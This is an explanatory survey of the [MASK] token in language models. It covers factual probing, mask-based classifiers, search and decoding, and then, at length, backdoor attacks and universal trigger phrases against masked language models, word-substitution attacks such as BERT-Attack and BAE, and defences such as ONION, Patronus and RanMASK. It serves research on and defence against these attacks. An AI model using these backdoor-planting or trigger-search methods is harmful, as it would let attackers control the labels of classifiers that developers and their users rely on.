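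The wording of a prompt can greatly affect a model's answer. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a model might fail on "Obama is a [MASK] by profession" but succeed on "Obama worked as a [MASK]". They collected alternative wordings from text and by paraphrasing, then combined the answers. This raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% without changing the model's weights. They concluded that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows.

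*AutoPrompt* (2020) generates prompts automatically, keeping tokens that raise the model's score for the right answers on a set of examples. It reported higher accuracy than hand-written prompts with BERT and the larger RoBERTa on sentiment analysis, inference between sentences, fact retrieval and relation extraction. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, adjusted the prompt's input vectors directly, without requiring that they match any real token, so the resulting prompt can't be typed as text. This found another 6.4% of LAMA's facts.

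Zhong and colleagues doubted that all of these gains reflected knowledge in the model. A search uses training facts to tell good prompts from bad, and the prompt can absorb information from those facts. A prompt tuned on thousands of birthplaces could make the model more likely to answer "London" for everyone. The model could then be right about people born in London without having stored anything about them. If so, the improved score is no longer a lower bound on the model's knowledge, because some of the answers come from the prompt. Zhong and colleagues ran control experiments to separate facts that a prompt draws out of the model from facts that the prompt itself has learned.

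Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested the opposite case, in which a small addition ought to leave the model's knowledge intact or reverse its answer. In one test they inserted a negation by hand, turning a statement about what birds can do into one about what they cannot. In the other they put a misleading word and a question mark in front, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]". They added misleading words only to statements that the larger BERT had completed correctly, so its score on them started at 100% and any later error was due to the added word.

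BERT tended to repeat the misleading word, and it filled in negated statements much as it filled in the originals. The paper's subtitle, *Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly*, illustrates both errors. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this research, reports that adding negation or irrelevant statements to LAMA's prompts sharply reduces accuracy. It also reports that BERT can guess some answers from shallow cues. For example, BERT may guess a person's native language from their name without having stored anything about that person.

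### Do the probes measure knowledge or wording?

They measure both at once, and much of the dispute comes from using one word for both. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates the two. A model has *encoded* a fact if it reproduces the fact in at least one suitable context, such as the original text cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact only if it answers correctly however the question is phrased and in both directions, naming the book when given the author and the author when given the book.

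By these definitions, Jiang and colleagues' lower bound is about encoding. Their rewordings show that a model can hold a fact but fail to produce it when the prompt is awkwardly worded. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), which tests each fact with many prompts, likewise finds that models hold more facts than even the best single template reveals. BERT's failure on Kassner and Schütze's tests doesn't conflict with these results, because those tests are about knowledge in the stricter sense.

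Zhong and colleagues' doubt remains a problem for the first definition, which counts a fact as encoded if even one prompt succeeds. A success is weaker evidence when someone has searched more freely for the prompt. Success with a plain sentence that a person might have written is better evidence than success with an optimized vector. Success with the original text is better still, though that text may also contain hints.

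The stricter definition matters more for someone trying to steer a prediction. BERT had "fly" stored and ranked it first under the standard template, but adding one word at the front moved "fly" out of first place. A stored fact raises the right word's score, but the context can also raise the scores of other words in the same softmax, including a word that has just appeared in the text.

These results describe models from 2018 to 2020, and current chat models may not fail in exactly the ways BERT did. Models since BERT are still sensitive to wording, though. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* also tested later left-to-right models and found that instruction tuning made them worse at recalling facts.

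### [MASK] as a general-purpose classifier

Interest in the method revived with ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT that was trained on newer data and accepts inputs of up to 8,000 tokens. Clavié and colleagues fine-tuned its 395-million-parameter version to follow instructions by filling in a single [MASK]. They started from FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, kept only examples with one-token answers, and limited the share of the largest datasets, which left 20 million examples. Each prompt contains the instruction, the text and the options, and ends with [MASK]. Just before [MASK], the prompt includes one of the vocabulary's unused reserved tokens, which the model learns to treat as a sign that the answer comes next.

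On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, the model scored 43.06% without having seen examples of the test, compared with 25% for guessing. Two left-to-right models of similar size scored 33.7% and 35.8%, and Llama 3.2 1B, which is more than twice as large, scored 45.83%. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the result applies to classifiers that need little compute, not to frontier models.

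The same training worked much less well on older encoders. RoBERTa-Large reached 33.11%, and GTE-en-MLM-Large, which has a modern design but less varied training data, reached 36.69%. Clavié and colleagues infer that the variety of training data matters most and the design somewhat less. This is only a reasonable guess, because they tested one model of each type.

They also compared the [MASK] method with the usual way of adapting BERT, which adds a new output layer for each task. After fine-tuning on seven tasks, the [MASK] method averaged 84.67 and the new layer 84.39. The largest difference was in sorting film reviews into five grades, where the [MASK] method scored 61.13 and the new layer 59.28. The comparison isn't quite even, because the [MASK] model had also been trained on the 20 million instruction examples. Still, it shows that a developer loses little by using [MASK] for every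 task.

To stop the model from forgetting its original skill, the team mixed 20% ordinary masked text into the training data, but a bug made [MASK] the correct answer for every hidden word in that text. The model quickly learned to give this useless answer whenever it saw several gaps. Yet it scored 43.06% on MMLU with the bug, compared with 41.83% after the team fixed it and 37.07% without any of the added text. The pattern held when they repeated training with different random seeds. They suspect that the useless examples keep the model from overfitting to the rest of the data, but they haven't tested this.

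The method's main weakness is still that it limits the model to one token, so the model can only choose among the answers listed in the prompt.

### Masks that expand a search query

In search, [MASK] does useful work without anyone reading a word from it. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, described a search model that gives every token of a query and of a document its own vector. To score a document, the software takes each query vector, finds the document vector that matches it best, and adds up the results:

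$$\text{score}(q, d) = \sum_{i} \max_{j} \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

Queries are often only a few words long, so ColBERT pads them to a fixed length with [MASK]. BERT's training makes it produce a vector at each mask for something that would fit the query. *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) gives the example of a query for "American Independence Day", where the masks might produce vectors close to "Fourth of July". A document that uses only "Fourth of July" can then score well. The mask vectors can also be close to words already in the query, which gives those words more weight.

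Khattab and Zaharia call the masks essential to ColBERT's effectiveness, but *JaColBERTv2.5* (2024), a later paper about a Japanese search model, describes their exact effect as understudied. It mentions one earlier system that always adds eight masks and another that uses none. Its own model rounds the query's length up to the next multiple of 32 and adds at least eight masks. A query of 20 tokens gets 12 masks, and a query of 30 gets 8, where the original rule would add 2.

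In earlier ColBERT models, the masks draw on the query's words, but not the reverse. *Jina-ColBERT-v2* (2024) tried letting the words draw on the masks too, which some researchers expect to make a model too dependent on its padding.

A search page can show users which of their words matched a document, but *Introducing Neural Bag of Whole-Words with ColBERTer* (2022) points out that it is hard to explain what each mask stands for. *MoganColBERT-TR*, a Turkish search model from August 2026, still pads its queries to 32 tokens in the original way. Its developers call the 32-token limit the model's most visible constraint, because a paragraph-length query doesn't fit.

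### Masks in left-to-right models

Left-to-right models normally run once for every token they write, but adding mask tokens can speed them up. In the Apple paper *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) add mask tokens to the end of the text so that one run predicts several tokens. The model predicts the next token at the last real token as usual, the token after that at the first mask, and so on.

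In one test, an unmodified model received the question "what is two plus two?" followed by meaningless placeholder tokens. At the placeholders, the right future words ranked among its top 200 candidates, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. The model had therefore computed something about later words before anyone trained it to do so. After fine-tuning with mask tokens, the right words ranked in the top 10.

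The full system uses Tulu3-8B, a chat model built on Llama 3, and eight mask tokens, each with its own new input vector. The original weights stay frozen, while training adjusts a set of small adapter weights and a small sampler network. The adapters are active only at mask positions, so ordinary predictions stay exactly the same. When the adapters were active everywhere, accuracy on a science test fell sharply during training.

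Predicting several gaps separately is a problem here too, so the sampler picks the words in order and takes each choice into account when making the next. For example, "Hong" at one mask leads to "Kong" at the following one. On the next run, the model checks the proposed words against its ordinary predictions and keeps them up to the first mismatch. A bad guess wastes some computation but can't change the text.

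With eight masks, the system could produce at most nine tokens per run. It averaged 3.17 tokens over 13 benchmarks, with 5.35 on programming, 5.22 on school mathematics and 1.91 on questions about obscure facts. Code and arithmetic contain long stretches in which one word nearly determines the next few. Additional masks bring smaller gains, since one mask gives 1.67 tokens per run and four give 2.69.

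Samragh and colleagues measure these speedups in runs of the model, not seconds. Each run also requires more computation, because the best version places a fresh set of masks after every unconfirmed word, for a total of 64 masks. The researchers consider this extra computation negligible for long texts. The time saved would probably be smaller on a busy server, where spare computing capacity is scarce.

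*Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) skips the training, feeds mask tokens to an unmodified left-to-right model, and explains mathematically when this works. Let $h_m$ be the model's internal vector at the mask, and $h_v$ the vector it would have had if the true next word stood there. The smaller the angle between them, the more likely the mask's top candidates include the correct following word. The paper reports that the later layers bring the two vectors closer together, but it doesn't explain how the relevant information gets into the mask's vector in the first place.

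## Trigger phrases and backdoors that control the prediction at [MASK]

A classifier that reads its label at [MASK] depends on the one vector the model computes there. Anyone who can make that vector the same for every input controls the label, regardless of what the review or news story contains. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried two ways of doing this in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*. The first is to plant a backdoor in a model before other people download it, and the second is to search an unmodified model for phrases that disturb its predictions.

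In both cases the attacker doesn't know what the model will later be used for. A developer downloads RoBERTa-large, puts each text into a cloze template, and fine-tunes the model on 16 labelled examples per class, or 64 for the two hardest tasks. The attacker then inserts a trigger into a text that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly, and the attack succeeds if the model misclassifies the altered text. Xu and colleagues used six datasets: fake reviews, fake news, hate speech on Twitter, two collections of film reviews (IMDB and SST), and news stories sorted by topic (AG). They tried four templates on each, two with a few hand-written words around [MASK] and two with [MASK] alone.

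### Tying a rare token to a fixed vector

The backdoor adapts an earlier attack that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) described in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. Their attack targeted the usual kind of classifier, where a new output layer reads the [CLS] vector. They continued the model's pre-training with an extra task that trained the output vector to match a fixed vector, chosen in advance, when one of six rare tokens appears in a text. The attacker doesn't need to know the labels, because whatever output layer a developer later adds will assign some label to that fixed vector.

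Xu and colleagues moved the attack to the vector at [MASK]. They added this loss to the ordinary one for predicting masked words:

$$\mathcal{L}_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\lVert h(x, t_k) - v_k\rVert_2$$

Here $D$ is a set of sentences that each contain a [MASK], and $h(x, t_k)$ is the vector at [MASK] when trigger $t_k$ is in sentence $x$. The loss is the distance between that vector and the trigger's target, $v_k$, averaged over the sentences and $K = 6$ triggers. The ordinary loss keeps the model working normally on clean text. One pass over 30,000 Wikipedia sentences was enough.

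The six targets form three pairs of opposite vectors, with each pair at right angles to the other two. Opposites are useful because the attacker can't choose the label. With dot-product scoring, "good" beats "bad" when $(e_{good} - e_{bad}) \cdot h$ is positive, so if $v$ leads to one label, $-v$ leads to the other. This is only approximately true for RoBERTa, which processes the vector a little further before scoring it. An attacker can test the triggers on the finished classifier to find out which label each one produces.

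The backdoor succeeded 99.5% of the time on average and at least 98.1% of the time on every dataset. Average accuracy on clean text was 82.9%, compared with 83.8% for a model without the backdoor, and the backdoored model was more accurate on SST. A developer who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place because it corrects only the errors that occur on the training examples. A rare token that never appears in those examples causes no errors, so training doesn't specifically push the model to break the token's link to $v_k$. Fine-tuning also tends to change the weights only slightly. Meanwhile, the classifier learns which vectors at [MASK] go with which label, and in doing so it assigns a label to each $v_k$.

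Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by sorting tokens into four levels according to how closely their input vectors resembled those of tokens in the fine-tuning data. Triggers that occurred in the data worked much less often than the rest, succeeding less than 20% of the time on a spam dataset. Success rose as the triggers' vectors became less similar to those in the data. Higher learning rates also weakened the backdoor, but they can lower accuracy on clean text. A larger dataset offers little protection by itself. Their BERT backdoor still succeeded 93% to 100% of the time on SST after fine-tuning on about 67,000 examples.

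The template matters more, because the [MASK] backdoor doesn't carry over to every kind of prompt. When Mei, Li and colleagues (2023) retested it in *NOTABLE*, it worked well with hand-written prompts but lost much of its success with prompts that software had found by automatic search. The backdoor had also worked with four templates per dataset that were not used in its training, so *NOTABLE* overstates the limitation when it describes the attack as requiring the user to adopt prompts that the attacker chose.

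Their own attack links the trigger to words instead of an arbitrary vector. It trains the model to predict any of a group of words with similar meanings, such as "Yes" and "Good", when the trigger is present. A developer's label words will probably be in that group or close to it. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on each of their six datasets, though they focused on tasks with two labels.

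### Phrases that disrupt an unmodified model

A planted backdoor only reaches people who download the altered model. For their second attack, Xu and colleagues used the public RoBERTa-large as it was. They reasoned that a phrase that makes a model worse at guessing missing words in general should also mislead classifiers built on that model. So they looked for a phrase $t$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x, y) \in D}\log p(y \mid x, t)$$

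where $x$ is an ordinary sentence with one word masked and $y$ is the missing word. The value falls as the model becomes less likely to give the right word. Nothing in the formula refers to sentiment, hate speech or any other task. AutoPrompt's search for better prompts aims for the opposite.

The phrases are three or five tokens long. Some sets contain general-purpose phrases, and others have separate phrases for use before and after [MASK]. The best set, which has separate five-token phrases for each position, had an average success rate of 49.9%. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with the other results from Xu and colleagues. The last column is for classifiers that read [CLS], which they attacked with phrases found specifically for that purpose.

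| Dataset | Backdoor at [MASK] | Five random words | Best phrase set, RoBERTa-large | Same phrases, BERT-large | Five-token phrases against [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 99.7 | 17.7 | 36.0 | 38.3 | 14.6 |
| Fake news | 99.8 | 12.8 | 61.8 | 47.7 | 2.9 |
| Hate speech | 99.6 | 29.2 | 51.1 | 47.6 | 10.0 |
| IMDB | 98.1 | 8.1 | 43.7 | 18.6 | 10.5 |
| SST | 99.9 | 33.0 | 62.6 | 49.4 | 12.0 |
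| AG | 100 | 5.6 | 43.9 | 45.9 | 5.8 |
| Average | 99.5 | 17.7 | 49.9 | 41.3 | 9.3 |

Many of the phrases look like text left over from web pages, such as button labels and scraps of code. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training data included web pages that hadn't been properly cleaned, and that the model learned false associations from this text. They inferred this from reading the phrases and didn't test it. The explanation doesn't easily account for the transfer to BERT-large, because BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, which contain far less of that material.

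The transfer result is also harder to interpret without a random-word baseline for BERT-large. The three-token phrases matched to position did slightly better on BERT-large (38.7% on average) than on the model they came from (36.0%). They may exploit a weakness that the two models share, or any odd words may easily disrupt BERT-large classifiers trained on so few examples.

### How much of the 49.9% comes from the phrases?

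Random words account for a good part of the flipped predictions. On SST, five random words changed a correct label 33.0% of the time, and the best phrases found by the search added about 30 percentage points. Averaged over the six datasets, the best phrases added 32 points to a random-word baseline of 17.7%. The search still has a large effect, but it is not responsible for all of the roughly half of predictions that flipped.

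An attack also counts as successful if any of the three phrases tried on a classifier works. The baseline had three attempts too, so the comparison is fair, but a single phrase succeeds less than 49.9% of the time. The average for one phrase is somewhere between about 17%, if no two phrases ever worked on the same text, and 49.9%, if all three always worked on the same texts. Only a spammer who can submit the same text repeatedly benefits from having all three phrases.

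The template makes an even bigger difference. With five-token phrases, the attack averaged about 65% against templates that contained only [MASK] and about 33% against those with hand-written words around it. For AG, the two figures were 60.5% and 7.6%. Surrounding words such as "news" probably keep the model's predictions close to the expected kind of answer. Even a short hand-written template gives some protection, though not on every task. The figure for fake news was 60.9% with hand-written templates.

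The phrases also succeeded less often as Xu and colleagues increased the number of training examples from 8 to 128 per class, whereas the planted backdoor's success rate hardly changed. The phrases are therefore mainly a danger to classifiers trained on very little data, the setting that cloze templates were meant for.

### Why classifiers that read [CLS] resist these phrases

To compare [MASK] with [CLS], Xu and colleagues searched for phrases that moved the pre-trained model's [CLS] vector as far as possible. They then tested the phrases on classifiers fine-tuned in the ordinary way, with a new output layer. Five-token phrases succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 7.0% for random words. Three-token phrases did slightly worse than random words, at 4.0% against 4.8%.

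The difference comes from how much of the original model the finished classifier still uses. A classifier that reads [MASK] keeps the path from the gap to a predicted word and adjusts it only slightly, so a phrase that disrupted this path before fine-tuning will often disrupt it afterward. RoBERTa's pre-training includes no task that reads [CLS], so fine-tuning has to give that vector a function. In plots of the vectors, fine-tuning moved [CLS] a long way, while adding the trigger barely moved it. An attacker who searches the original model for a trigger is therefore working with a [CLS] vector that has little to do with the one the finished classifier uses.

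Failing to find such phrases doesn't prove that none exist, and the result applies only to an attacker who has nothing but the pre-trained model. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor works through the [CLS] vector because its trigger sends every text to the same extreme point, which survives fine-tuning much better than a small disturbance does.

Searching against one particular classifier can also work. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) restricted the search by part of speech and favoured phrases to which a language model assigns high probability. The resulting phrases looked more natural and cut accuracy on SST to as little as 4% when turning positive predictions negative, and to 12% when turning negative predictions positive. Training on the phrases raised accuracy from 12% to 48%, still no better than chance with two labels.

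### Filtering out-of-place words

Both attacks by Xu and colleagues insert words that don't belong in the text, so their proposed defence tries to remove them. It uses GPT-2 Large to measure the text's perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the words), then measures it again with each word left out in turn. If leaving out a word lowers the perplexity, the filter deletes that word.

The filter cut the best phrase set's success rate from 62.6% to 14.4% on SST and from 51.1% to 17.9% on hate speech. It was much less effective against the backdoor, which still succeeded 79.7% of the time on SST and 87.9% on hate speech. Accuracy on clean text fell by 2.5 points on SST and 5.0 on hate speech, because the filter also deletes ordinary words.

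Some of the backdoor's resilience comes from the scoring rule, which counts an attack as a success if any one trigger works. Suppose three of the six triggers lead to the wrong label for a given review. The filter then has to catch all three. If it caught each one 59% of the time, independently, the attack would still succeed about 80% of the time. The filter may be considerably better against a single trigger than the reported rate suggests, but an attacker who can keep trying can use several.

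Xu and Wang (2024), a different team, got worse results from a similar filter in *LinkPrompt*. The success rate of the position-matched type of five-token phrase fell only from 62.6% to 41.6% on SST, and accuracy on clean text dropped by 9.8 points on SST and 15.9 points on hate speech. Their filter deletes a word when its effect on perplexity passes a threshold, and the choice of threshold may explain part of the difference. Either way, the first paper's favourable figures depend on the filter's design.

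They also added a second term to the attack's objective, which rewards each token for being likely after the ones before it. The resulting phrases read more smoothly, but people still found them unnatural, and they are unrelated to the text around them. Some of the weaker ones became more successful after filtering, by up to 17 points, probably because the filter deleted words in the review that supported the right label and left the trigger in place.

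### Newer tests on encoder models

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, retested the older backdoors on BERT with nine classification tasks. The attack of Zhang and colleagues averaged 45% after fine-tuning, compared with 11% in the same kind of test on a clean model. On spam it reached 31%, where the original paper reported 92% to 99%. The original figures count the best trigger for each label, which favours the attack, and differences in fine-tuning may explain the rest of the gap.

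A related backdoor in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) held up much better in the retest, where two variants averaged 90% and 91%. This attack also tied triggers to output vectors chosen in advance. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a backdoor of this type, but developers can't rely on it to do so.

The retest also covered several defences. The figures below are averages over Zhao and colleagues' nine tasks, for the older attack and for the first variant of the stronger one.

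| Defence | Zhang and colleagues' backdoor | Shen and colleagues' backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 90% |
| Removing out-of-place words | 26% | 46% |
| Pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean text | 18% | 54% |
| X-GRAAD | 45% | 78% |
| Patronus, with further training | 11% | 10% |

The word filter here is ONION, which Xu and colleagues had simplified for their own defence. It roughly halved the stronger attack's success but lowered accuracy by about five points. Pruning, which Zhang and colleagues had called a promising direction, works fairly well on their attack but much less well on the stronger one. X-GRAAD, from *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), uses attention and gradients to find suspicious tokens and adds noise to them. *Unmasking Backdoors* also tested it on *BadPre* (2021), a backdoor that causes errors without aiming for a particular label. X-GRAAD's weak results here come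 from a competing team, so they need independent confirmation.

These backdoors work because the trigger gives different texts nearly the same output vector, and Patronus uses this effect to find trigger words. In a clean BERT, the average cosine similarity between a text's vectors with and without a trigger word was 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. In a backdoored BERT it was 0.08, while different texts with the same trigger had a similarity of 0.99. Patronus then fine-tunes the model on correctly labeled texts that contain the words it found, so that the trigger no longer predicts the label.

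The method detected 435 of 436 backdoored models and raised no alarm on 15 clean ones, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. It found nearly all single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers, which the tokenizer may split into several pieces. Zhao and colleagues argue that the further training disables the missed triggers too, because all of them lead to the same region of the vector space. The attacks' low success rates after training support this.

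A search through the vocabulary can't find a trigger that isn't a word. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, and its success rate stayed close to 100% across the model sizes it covers. Those models generate text, so the result doesn't directly apply to classifiers that read [MASK], but it does show that deleting strange words won't stop every backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that existing detectors are also sensitive to the model's architecture and to the task, which is a problem for anyone checking a model before deciding what to use it for.

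Phrases found in RoBERTa-large can also affect models that don't use [MASK]. Xu and Wang tried theirs on GPT-3.5-turbo and reported success rates from 24% to 64%. The highest rate was for fake news, where the model was right only 55% of the time without the phrases. A model whose accuracy is close to chance will change many of its answers after any edit, and this test had no random-word baseline. The evidence from Llama 2 is better because the phrases clearly beat random words there.

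The Patronus tests covered eight families of encoders from roughly 2018 to 2021, including BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, but not ModernBERT. Clavié and colleagues built a classifier from ModernBERT that takes its answers from the prediction at [MASK], so the same backdoor could in principle work on it. However, they trained it on 20 million examples, while Xu and colleagues used at most 128 per class. Phrases found in the unmodified model would probably lose much of their effect after so much training, but a planted backdoor might survive, particularly if its trigger is rare enough not to appear in the training examples.

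## Masking input words to attack and to defend text classifiers

Most text classifiers predict a label using an added output layer and never receive [MASK] in normal use. But anyone running one can replace some words in a text with [MASK], or insert it beside them, and see how the label changes. Attackers do this to find the words most worth changing, and defenders do it to hide words that an attacker may have changed.

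### Ranking words by masking them

To see which words a decision depends on, software can mask one word at a time and run the classifier again. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, define the importance of word $w_i$ in a sentence $S$ as

$$I_{w_i} = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\setminus w_i})$$

where $o_y$ is the classifier's score for the correct label $y$, and $S_{\setminus w_i}$ is the sentence with [MASK] in place of $w_i$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores "The cast is excellent" at 4.0 for positive. If the score drops to 0.5 when "excellent" is masked and to 3.8 when "cast" is masked, their importances are 3.5 and 0.2. The attacker needs the classifier's scores for this, but not its weights.

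Li and colleagues tested the ranking on MNLI, where the classifier was right 85.1% of the time before the attack. Changing the most important words first reduced accuracy to 7.9%. Changing words in random order reduced it to 20.2%, and starting with the least important words reduced it to 27.2%, even though both changed more of the text. So the ranking makes the attack more effective, but an attacker can still lower accuracy a lot without it.

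The ranking can miss words that duplicate each other. If a review calls a film both "excellent" and "superb", masking either one may barely change the score, even though the decision depends on the pair. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) ranks words by deleting them instead of masking. This avoids giving the classifier a token that appeared in pre-training but not in fine-tuning, but the shortened sentence may be ungrammatical.

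### Letting BERT choose the replacements

Both attacks then use a masked language model to suggest replacement words. BERT-Attack, by Li and colleagues, leaves the chosen word visible at this stage, because with the word masked, the model's suggestions may have little to do with the original meaning. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", for example, "dog" fits just as well. BERT can make predictions at a visible word because its training sometimes left the words it had to predict in place. The attack tries BERT's top suggestions until the label changes. If none of them works, it keeps the most damaging one and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

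BAE does use [MASK], either in place of a word or as an extra token beside it. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that BERT may then turn "the food was good" into "the food was bad", which is fluent but reverses the meaning. They discard a suggestion if a separate sentence-comparison model rates the new sentence as too different from the original, or if a replacement is a different part of speech from the word it replaces. For sentiment tasks, both teams also remove known antonyms.

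The table shows the accuracy of BERT classifiers before and after each attack. The BAE rows show results for the version of the attack that replaces a word and then inserts another beside it.

| Attack | Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Yelp reviews | 157 | 95.6% | 5.1% |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 11.4% |
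| BERT-Attack | AG news stories | 43 | 94.2% | 10.6% |
| BERT-Attack | Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 15.5% |
| BAE | Yelp sentences | 12 | 95.0% | 12.0% |
| BAE | IMDB sentences | 18 | 85.0% | 16.0% |
| BAE | Subjective or objective sentences | 23 | 97.0% | 58.5% |

BERT-Attack changed only 4.4% of the words in the IMDB reviews, or about nine words per review. It needed 454 queries to the classifier on average, nearly half of them to rank the words. Its IMDB results aren't comparable with BAE's, because BAE's test used only 100 single sentences.

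### Did the altered texts keep their meaning?

An attack of this kind exposes an error only if the correct label stays the same. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* say an altered text isn't an adversarial example if people would label it differently or couldn't decide on a label. The accuracy figures above were calculated without this check.

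Both teams asked three people to label a mixture of original and altered texts. For BERT-Attack, the majority label was correct for 91% of original IMDB reviews and 85% of altered ones. On MNLI it fell from 90% to 70%. Li and colleagues attribute the MNLI drop to the many words shared by the two sentences in each example, since changing one of those words can confuse a reader. That may be true, but the drop also means that some of the attack's successes on MNLI are texts whose original label no longer clearly applies. Still, the classifier's accuracy fell far more than people's did, so most of the flipped predictions were probably real errors.

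In BAE's tests on three datasets, people recognized the original sentiment in 90% to 96% of unaltered texts, 84% to 85% of texts with replacements alone, and 79% to 84% of texts with both replacements and insertions. Yet the automatic similarity score was higher for texts with both changes than for those with replacements alone. Garg and Ramakrishnan take this as evidence that such scores are a poor substitute for human judgment.

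Even when people choose the same label, the meaning may have changed. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, replacing "highly recommend" with "inordinately recommend" flips the classifier's label from positive to negative. Most readers would still call the review positive, but "inordinately" suggests that the praise is excessive. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the replacements are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words. *Breaking BERT* (2025), a later paper on attacking Twitter sentiment classifiers, describes BERT-Attack's texts as fluent and faithful in meaning, which is a stronger claim than the human ratings support.

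### Voting over randomly masked copies

An altered text often stops fooling a classifier when any of its altered words is masked. Zeng and colleagues used this in a defence called RanMASK. It makes many copies of the input, masks a different random set of words in each, classifies every copy, and returns the most common label. The developer trains the classifier beforehand on texts with the same share of words masked.

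RanMASK can also give a guarantee, called a certificate, that no change to a certain number of words will alter the label. Suppose a ten-word sentence has three words left visible. There are 120 ways to choose those three words. If an attacker changes one word, 84 of the 120 copies hide it. The attack leaves those copies unchanged, so the classifier gives them the same labels as before. Only the votes from the other 36 copies, or 30%, can change. When there are two possible labels, the winning label is safe if it had more than 80% of the votes on the clean sentence, because it keeps a majority even after losing 30 points.

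If the attacker changes two words, only 56 of the 120 copies hide both. The votes of the other 64 copies (53%) could change, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous decision, so this bound cannot certify any prediction.

For a text of $h$ words with $k$ left visible and $d$ changed, the share of votes that can move is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

and the winning label is safe if its share of the clean votes exceeds $0.5 + \Delta$. The table gives this threshold for the ten-word sentence.

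| Words left visible | One word changed | Two words changed | Three words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 70% | 88% | No certificate |
| 3 | 80% | No certificate | No certificate |

Hiding more words lowers the threshold, but it also leaves the classifier with less information, so the classifier may not reach even the lower threshold.

### A gap in the published certificate

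Zeng and colleagues use a less demanding condition. An attacker can only take votes away from a label in copies that voted for it originally, so they multiply $\Delta$ by a factor $\beta$:

$$p - \beta\Delta > 0.5$$

Here $p$ is the label's share of all clean votes, and $\beta$ is its share among only the copies in which a changed word is visible. Since nobody knows in advance which words an attacker will change, Zeng and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to $p$. They found that the two were very close when averaged over randomly chosen positions. In the ten-word example, this lowers the threshold for one changed word from 80% to 71%, but two changed words still can't be certified.

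This certificate can fail because an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. Suppose the ten-word sentence contains the word "love", and all 36 copies that show it vote positive. Of the other 84 copies, 52 vote positive, so the total is 88 of 120, or 73%, which is above the 71% threshold. The attacker then misspells "love" so that those 36 copies vote negative. Only 52 positive votes remain, or 43%, and the label flips despite the certificate. For this word $\beta$ is 1, not 0.73, and under the simple bound the sentence would correctly not have been certified.

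Zeng and colleagues report that they can certify more than half of AG news stories against any change to five words, and more than half of SST sentences against any change to two. For a news story of 43 words with four visible, the five-word certificate requires 84% of the votes under their condition and 90% under the simple bound. The published figures are therefore probably too high as worst-case guarantees. A long text has too many possible copies to try them all, so the software estimates $p$ from 5,000 random copies and uses a lower limit with 95% confidence.

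### The cost in accuracy and computation

The five-word result on AG requires masking 90% of the words, which leaves about four visible in a typical story. At that rate, RoBERTa, the model behind these figures, classifies 91.1% of clean stories correctly, compared with 96.2% when 40% of the words are masked. The topic often remains recognizable because a news story contains many words related to it.

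Sentiment often depends on one or two words, and heavy masking usually hides them. On SST, clean accuracy falls from 92.4% with 30% of the words masked to 83.3% with 70% masked, the minimum for the two-word certificate. With 90% masked, accuracy is 49.6%, no better than guessing. But light masking sometimes helps. On IMDB, masking 30% of the words raises clean accuracy by about 1.5 points, perhaps because it keeps the model from relying on irrelevant words.

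The classifier must also process every copy. Zeng and colleagues used 100 copies per text in their attack tests. For certified predictions, they used 1,000 copies to make the prediction and another 5,000 for the certificate.

*RobustMask* (2025) applies the same approach to search, where an attacker alters a document to change its ranking. It averages over many masked copies instead of checking every possible altered document.

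### Why voting can look safer than it is

RanMASK also did better than an unprotected classifier in tests with real attacks, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on how the software combines the copies. It can count votes or average the classifier's scores. With BERT as the classifier on AG, accuracy under BERT-Attack was as follows:

| Defence | Counting votes | Averaging scores |
|---|---|---|
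| None | 16.3% (single prediction) | 16.3% (single prediction) |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 63.0% | 25.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 46.3% | 38.3% |

The version with 5% masking looks best under voting, even though it can certify almost no changes. BERT-Attack changes one word at a time and checks whether the score for the correct label falls. With little masking, the copies nearly all agree, so a single change rarely moves a vote and the attacker can't tell which changes are making progress. The attacker can still tell from averaged scores. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging when testing a defence, though they expect voting to help in deployed systems. That benefit may not last if attackers switch to methods that need only the final label or that change several words at once.

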